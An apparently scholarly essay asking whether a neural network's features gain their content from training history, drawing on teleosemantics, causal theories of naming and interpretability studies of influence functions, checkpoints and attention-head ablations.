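On other theories, the duplicate has content immediately. Papineau (2022) describes two in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*. On *success semantics*, a belief is true in the circumstances in which the actions it prompts would satisfy the believer's desires. *Non-aetiological teleosemantics* keeps the idea of function, but defines a function as whatever now contributes to an organism's flourishing. On this second theory, a duplicate that reliably picks poisonous berries can count as making a mistake. Shea objects that far too many effects would be beneficial in some environment,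 and that we need the past to say which environment counts. The theory is even harder to apply to a network, because it's unclear what flourishing would be for one.

Papineau concedes that history adds little to our understanding of how representation works at present. He defends the historical view as a discovery about what representing systems have in common, like the discovery that water is H₂O. A liquid that looked like water but had another composition would not be water, and Swampman would likewise only appear to represent things. He admits that the argument works only because there are no swamp creatures. If they were common, apparent representers would not all share a history of selection.

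Peter Schulte objects that being H₂O explains why water behaves as it does, but a history of selection doesn't explain what a state does now, since Swampman's states do the same things without that history. Papineau answers that what unifies a kind need not be inside its members. Even if he is right, a network's history doesn't help predict or control it, so labeling GPT-2 and its twin differently would be pointless for those purposes. The case for history is stronger when the label is a name.

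### Names and the chains behind them

Someone who believes only that Einstein invented the atomic bomb is wrong about Einstein, and so must be referring to him. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* recounts this example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. It also describes a person who overhears a conversation about Botticelli and takes Botticelli for a kind of pasta, but still refers to the painter. In these cases, the speaker's beliefs can't be what connects the name to its bearer. Kripke proposed that a causal chain connects them instead. Somebody names a thing, others pick up the name from them, and each later speaker refers to whatever the previous one did.

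Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about words for kinds of things. He imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but they would have been talking about different liquids.

Suppose that writers on both planets had produced identical texts, and that a laboratory on each planet trained a network on them with the same random seed. The two networks would have identical weights. If networks inherit reference from their texts, "water" would refer to H₂O in one and to XYZ in the other. Unlike the accidental network, both would have a full training history, and the same mechanism would have different content in each because their histories differ.

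A causal chain can also lead back to the wrong thing. Gareth Evans pointed out in 1973 that "Madagascar" originally named part of the African mainland, until Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and applied the name to the island. Every later use traces back to the mainland, yet the name now refers to the island. Evans concluded that a name refers to the *dominant source* of the information people associate with it, and that the dominant source can change. He didn't think dominance depended only on the amount of information.

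Michael Devitt explained such shifts in reference by *multiple grounding*. A first naming ties a name to its bearer, and so does each later use of the name in a direct encounter with the bearer. "Madagascar" changed its reference as people used the name in more and more encounters with the island. This gives a precise sense in which several histories can ground one concept. Each encounter ties the name to the same thing, and the name would still refer to it without many of those encounters.

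### A word learned from millions of texts

Suppose that 900 texts in a network's training data go back to people who dealt with a novelist named Anna Weiss, that 100 go back to people who dealt with a painter of the same name, and that the network represents both women with one feature. For Devitt, the feature has 900 groundings in the novelist and 100 in the painter. Evans would probably say that it stands for the novelist and that the paintings are misinformation about her. But if developers then trained the network on 20,000 texts about the painter, she could become the dominant source, and the novels would be the misinformation. A label naming only the dominant source is therefore an alternative to the disjunctive label "the novelist or the painter", and the choice between the two labels depends on where the texts came from.

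Several philosophers think that language models inherit reference in roughly this way. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever discuss SmartCredit, a neural network that processes people's financial details. They argue that we cannot learn what its outputs are about from its connection strengths, because this depends on its environment and the social practices around it. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that the strings of letters a model receives have histories that connect them to the world, and that this may be enough for the model's words to refer. Steffen Koch applies Kripke's chains directly, arguing that a model learns to use names as the writers of its training texts used them.

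*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Koch's account of training. It argues that training treats texts as data about sequences of words, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in books by Kant. Someone who does that isn't continuing a conversation with Kant. The essay grants that a model's sentences can be true, but says this is because its designers built it to give true answers, much as a thermostat's display can state the temperature. On this view, an accidental duplicate of a model would state no truths.

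The essay partly relies on ChatGPT's description of its own workings, which is weak evidence. Its comparison with counting would also rule out meaning in children, since a description of the changes in a child's brain wouldn't mention meaning either. But the objection does identify a gap, because on Kripke's account a hearer has to intend to use the name as the speaker did, and it isn't clear that a network intends anything. The designers' intentions fill this gap for the model's answers, but not for its features, because no designer planned a feature for Texas.

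Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023) ask whether a model's internal states carry information about the world, and whether training has given those states the function of carrying it. They don't require intentions. They think training on human preferences can provide such a function, because it rewards answers for being correct about the world. Whether it does depends on what the raters can recognise. If they also reward popular misconceptions, the function could be to track what people accept.

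All these arguments concern things that a text-only model is exposed to only through what people have written about them. A model doesn't need a chain of speakers to connect it to plural nouns, because they are in its training text.

### Features shared across languages and media

If separate bodies of text can ground one concept, we might expect a single feature to respond to all of them. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, along with features specific to the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in each language. The languages therefore share part of a mechanism, though Karne's results for Serbian show that this sharing has gaps.

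Sharing can also extend to images. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained an SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet on text alone and found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge that was also active on photographs of the bridge.

Programming languages make it easier to list the concepts in advance. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, studied 58 concepts in Python and 57 in Rust, such as loops and imports, in two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. For each concept, Wilam wrote prompts that used it in many ways and kept the MLP neurons that were active on all of them. Six of seven pairs of equivalent Python and Rust constructs shared neurons in one model, and all seven did in the other. This overlap means little unless it exceeds the overlap between unrelated constructs, especially since nearly every neuron in Qwen's later layers passed the threshold for being active.

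Even if a network used exactly the same feature for "small" in English and French, this would not establish how it learned the feature, because different training histories may produce networks that look the same. The network might have learned the feature from both languages together. Or it might have learned it from English and only later connected *petit* to it, in which case French text extended the feature's range without helping to create it.

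### Tracing a feature to its data

*Influence functions* estimate how a network would change if one training example had counted for more or less. Let θ be the trained weights, L(z, θ) the loss on the example z, and f(θ) the quantity of interest, such as a unit's activation on "many sheep". If training has reached a minimum of the average loss and z then receives a small additional weight ε, the minimum moves by about −ε H⁻¹∇L(z, θ), where the matrix H describes how the average loss curves around θ. The influence of z on f is therefore

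I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

A model with one weight, θ, shows both the idea and a limitation. Let the loss on a number x be ½(θ − x)². The best θ is then the average of the data, H is 1, and the influence of x on θ is x − θ. For the data 0, 2 and 4, θ is 2. Removing the 4 means setting ε to −1/3, so the formula predicts that θ will fall by 2/3, but it falls by 1. With thousands of examples, the error from removing one would be tiny, but the error can be large again if researchers add up the influences of a whole body of text.

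In large networks, training doesn't stop exactly at a minimum and H is too big to invert, so researchers approximate. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2023 for models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that in larger models, the most influential training texts resembled the prompt more in topic and less in wording, and influence carried over better from one language to another. This is evidence that text in one language can contribute to an ability in another, and it is more direct than the evidence from shared activity. However, they measured influence on the model's outputs, not on individual features.

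In this form, the method also provides less information about training history than it seems to, because its formula uses only the final weights and a set of texts. Applied to the accidental network and GPT-2's training data, it would return the same numbers as for GPT-2, attributing influence to texts that the accidental network never saw. The method estimates what would change if the texts were different, so researchers need separate evidence that the network learned from them at all.

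Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, record the stages between random weights and the finished network. Every real model has such a history, as Trott observes in *How a model got its weights*. In 2024, Curt Tigges and colleagues followed circuits in Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. They found that abilities and the kinds of components behind them emerged at similar points in models of different sizes, but the attention heads that did a particular job could change while the overall algorithm stayed the same. The heads that do a job in a finished model may therefore not be the ones that first gave it the ability.

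A checkpoint dates a change but doesn't identify the texts that caused it, because thousands of texts go by between one checkpoint and the next. For that, researchers can train new networks on parts of the data. If a network trained on both ordinary prose and grammar exercises has a feature for plural nouns, two further runs, with the amount of text held constant, would show what each source can do:

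| Feature after prose only | Feature after exercises only | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | Either source is sufficient |
| yes | no | Only prose is sufficient |
| no | yes | Only exercises are sufficient |
| no | no | Neither source is sufficient alone |

The first row still doesn't show that both sources contributed to the original network. If the prose came first and the network had learned plurals before it saw any exercises, the exercises added little. Checkpoints and a record of the data order can show whether this happened. Researchers therefore need both this evidence and the new runs to claim that one feature has two training histories, in the strong sense that either would have been enough to produce it.

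### Models with different training

Published models already provide a rough version of this experiment, since different developers train on different data. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared three models that each use about a billion parameters per token on four tasks, including indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John. For each model, Xu selected attention heads by where they attend, ablated them by replacing their outputs with averages, and compared the effect with that of ablating ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The last three columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after ablating each type of head.

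| Model | Training data | Accuracy before | Heads attending to the previous token | Heads attending to the right name | Heads attending to the repeated name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | The Pile | 90.4% | −82 | +7 | −33 |
| OLMo 1B | DCLM | 87.8% | +6 | −17 | −32 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | DCLM | 58.6% | +26 | −18 | +1 |

A different type of head mattered most in each model. The contrast is clearest in the first column of changes, where the same ablation nearly destroys the ability in Pythia but slightly improves accuracy in OLMo. Other differences are less certain. Using a single random control, Xu called the specificity of OLMo's repeated-name heads essentially infinite, because ablating random heads had improved accuracy. Across ten controls, however, ablating random heads lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3.

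Xu also reports that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model have the same most important type of head with a similar effect size. Without the condition about effect size, this would be false, because previous-token heads were the most important type in OLMoE on three of the four tasks.

The comparison doesn't show that the data caused the differences. Pythia and OLMo differ in architecture as well as data. OLMo and OLMoE have similar data, but OLMoE is a *mixture of experts*, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. To isolate the effect of history, researchers would have to vary only the data. They would also need repeated runs with different random seeds, because the seed can change which features an SAE learns and might change a circuit too.

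Wilam's two models, Qwen and DeepSeek, agreed more. The *concept fraction* is the share of neurons active for a construct, such as a loop, that are not also active for its keyword in comments and strings. Constructs with a high fraction in one model tended to have a high one in the other, with rank correlations of 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust. But the fraction peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. Wilam concludes that models share content but organise computation differently. The claim about shared content goes too far, because both models can have neurons that respond to a construct and not to its keyword in comments and strings, without those neurons having the same content.

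Landau and Keren make this point about the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the proposal that large models converge on one representation because they approximate one reality. The evidence for it is that different models increasingly agree on which inputs are similar. Landau and Keren cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues in which much of this agreement disappeared after correcting for chance. Landau and Keren argue that even real agreement wouldn't determine what the models represent. The two "water" networks would agree perfectly but, if Putnam is right, refer to different liquids.

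Differences between models also don't show that any one model has several mechanisms. If one person recognises a friend by face and another by voice, each may have only one way of recognising them. Xu claims to have found a second, redundant route inside Pythia, but the results fit two stages of one mechanism better than two routes. Ablating the late heads that attend to either name lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 37.6% and left the model slightly favouring the wrong name, although the early previous-token heads were intact. Ablating the early heads had already lowered accuracy by 82 points with the late ones intact. If either group could do the task alone, accuracy should have held up when the other was ablated.
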